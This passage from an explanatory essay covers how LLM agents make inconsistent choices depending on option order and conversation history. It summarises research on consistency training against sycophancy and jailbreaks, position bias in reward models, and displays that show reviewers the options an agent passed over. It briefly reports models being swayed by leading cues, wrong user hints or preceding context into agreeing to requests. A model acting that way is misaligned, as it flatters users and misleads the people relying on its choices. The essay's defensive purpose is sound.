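Developers can also try to make the model itself more consistent, for example by removing contradictory examples from its training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers to the same questions in both orders. Wherever its preferences formed a cycle, they ranked the answers in the cycle by their number of wins and discarded the judgments that contradicted this ranking. They used the remaining data, about 80% of the original, to train a smaller model to judge answers.

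Inconsistency here means the share of answers that belonged to a cycle. This measure gives much higher figures than the share of triples that form a cycle, because one large cycle can include many answers. The share averaged 64.3% for models trained on all the data and 50.5% for models trained on the filtered data. In a separate comparison, discarding a random 20% of the data had little overall effect, so the improvement came from the choice of what to discard.

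Half the answers still belonged to a cycle, and agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The filter makes a model follow the majority of its teacher's judgments, which can be consistently wrong.

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant changes to a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt with an added cue, such as a leading question, as it would without the cue. One method matched the model's written answers with and without the cue, and another matched its internal activity. Both made the model less susceptible to the cues. The training examples come from the model's own answers to prompts without the cue, so they don't become outdated as the model improves.

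*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two methods that match other parts of a model's internal activity, including how it distributes its attention. It also applies consistency training to pressure that builds over several turns, which is closer to what a persistent user might do.

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant training result for stepwise choice. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B maths problems either all at once or in pieces over several turns. It solved 90.2% of the complete problems but only 65.9% of those that arrived in pieces. When the same pieces were put into one message, in the same order, it solved 87.4%. Most of the drop therefore came from answering along the way, because the model's early guesses stayed in the conversation and influenced its final answer.

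To correct this, the researchers used a frozen copy of the same model as a teacher. The teacher was given the complete problem and scored each word of the answer that the trained copy gave at the end of the staged conversation. Training then made the trained copy more likely to use words the teacher scored highly. Its accuracy rose to 82.5% on staged problems and stayed at 90.2% on complete problems. It also improved on five other kinds of task, such as writing code and summarising documents, although it was trained only on maths.

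Two other models gained less on maths, with 7.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.7 for Qwen3-4B. The trained model also learns any mistakes the teacher makes with the full information. The purchasing assistant would learn to reproduce the choice it makes when it sees the full list, which helps only if that choice is good. None of these experiments trained a model on choices between products or suppliers.

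Training can leave some bias in place even when it targets position directly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested. Reward models score answers during the training of other models, so their biases can spread to those models. Removing information about position from the reward models' internal activity significantly reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and worked better on some models than on others.

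### Asking again in a fresh conversation

A company that can't retrain its model can ask the final question again in a fresh conversation before the agent acts. If the answer changes more often than it does between fresh conversations, the earlier turns probably influenced it.

The repeated question should include the full list of options, in more than one order. In the supplier example, the assistant would still answer "C or D?" with D, so only a question that brings back A and B can reveal the mistake.

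A fresh conversation also loses useful context. The user may have explained that A can't deliver to the company's new warehouse, and an assistant without that information would recommend A. The maths experiment suggests keeping the user's facts and leaving out the assistant's earlier answers. The single-message version did this and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Prompts alone recovered less accuracy. A reset-then-answer prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy on staged problems from 65.9% to 72.8%, and a prompt to wait for complete information before answering raised it to 67.0%. A company that wants its agent to collect all the quotes before choosing may therefore need software that enforces this.

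The software should also copy the facts into the new conversation word for word. If the user writes the summary, they can leave out a supplier or describe D more favourably, and so steer the agent's choice despite the other defences.

A fresh answer isn't always the more cautious one. All nine models in Jordan's experiment agreed to a request more often when it came with nothing before it than when it followed a harmless question. If the two answers disagree, that is a reason to review the request, but the fresh answer shouldn't automatically be preferred.

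### Showing what the agent passed over

People who review an agent's work can catch a bad choice only if they think of the alternatives. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) propose showing the paths an agent could have taken but didn't. They tested the idea with 48 people who had some knowledge of statistics.

Each participant estimated the answer to a research question, such as how having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and then looked at what they believed were AI-produced analyses of real data. They saw a single analysis for one question, and three or nine analyses based on different but defensible choices for another. The researchers always used the lowest or highest result for the single analysis, to see whether people would accept an extreme answer.

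People who saw several analyses gave the extreme results less weight when they revised their estimates, by 0.28 on a scale where 0 means ignoring a result and 1 means adopting it completely. Their estimates also ended up closer to the middle of the range of results. When the researchers asked what participants would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative variable or statistical model, so a reviewer who sees only the agent's choice will probably not supply the missing options.

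People took about 138 seconds longer to review the display and reported more mental effort. Nine alternatives seemed to reduce reliance on extreme results a little more than three did, but the difference was uncertain. Three may be a sensible number for a routine purchase.

For the purchasing assistant, an order confirmation could list D with the suppliers it replaced and note that A is cheaper, faster and better. This would help an employee who had reached D by accident. It would not stop the employee with a cousin at D, so for larger orders a manager should see it too. The supplier comparison is also much simpler than a set of statistical analyses, so it would probably take less time to read.

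### Cost and changes of mind

Using every defence on every decision would waste time and money. Direct computing costs may be small. At the price Rajput and colleagues paid for requests to Jev, the 380 questions for 20 options would cost less than a cent. An agent that reasons at length before each answer would cost far more and might keep the user waiting. A company could check every final choice against the options the agent has dropped, and use the full procedure only for expensive orders or when that check finds a problem.

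A more serious objection is that a very consistent agent may ignore a user who has changed their mind for good reasons. Suppose a production line stops and the company needs parts tomorrow. Speed now matters more than price, so an assistant that sticks to last week's choice is no longer useful. Remembering rejected options can cause similar trouble. If A has sold out since the assistant turned it down, refusing D because A was better could leave the company with no parts.

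The solution to both problems is to separate new information from a new presentation. When the user reports that A has sold out or that speed now comes first, the assistant should update its facts or criteria and compare the remaining suppliers again. It should keep its choice if the user only reorders the options or asks about a different pair.

This distinction is harder to build into a model through training. In another test, Lin, Liu and colleagues took fully specified maths problems and added a wrong answer as a hint from the user. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 63.1%, while the trained model still got 88.3% right. Ignoring the hint was correct there, but a user's genuine correction can look similar. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments left out the corrections and changing intentions found in real conversations. Developers could pair each consistency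 test with one in which the user supplies a real correction, and count it as a failure if the model's answer doesn't change.

A user can still lie about having a new priority. But the employee who wants D would have to write down a false reason, such as an invented urgent deadline, and a manager could check it.
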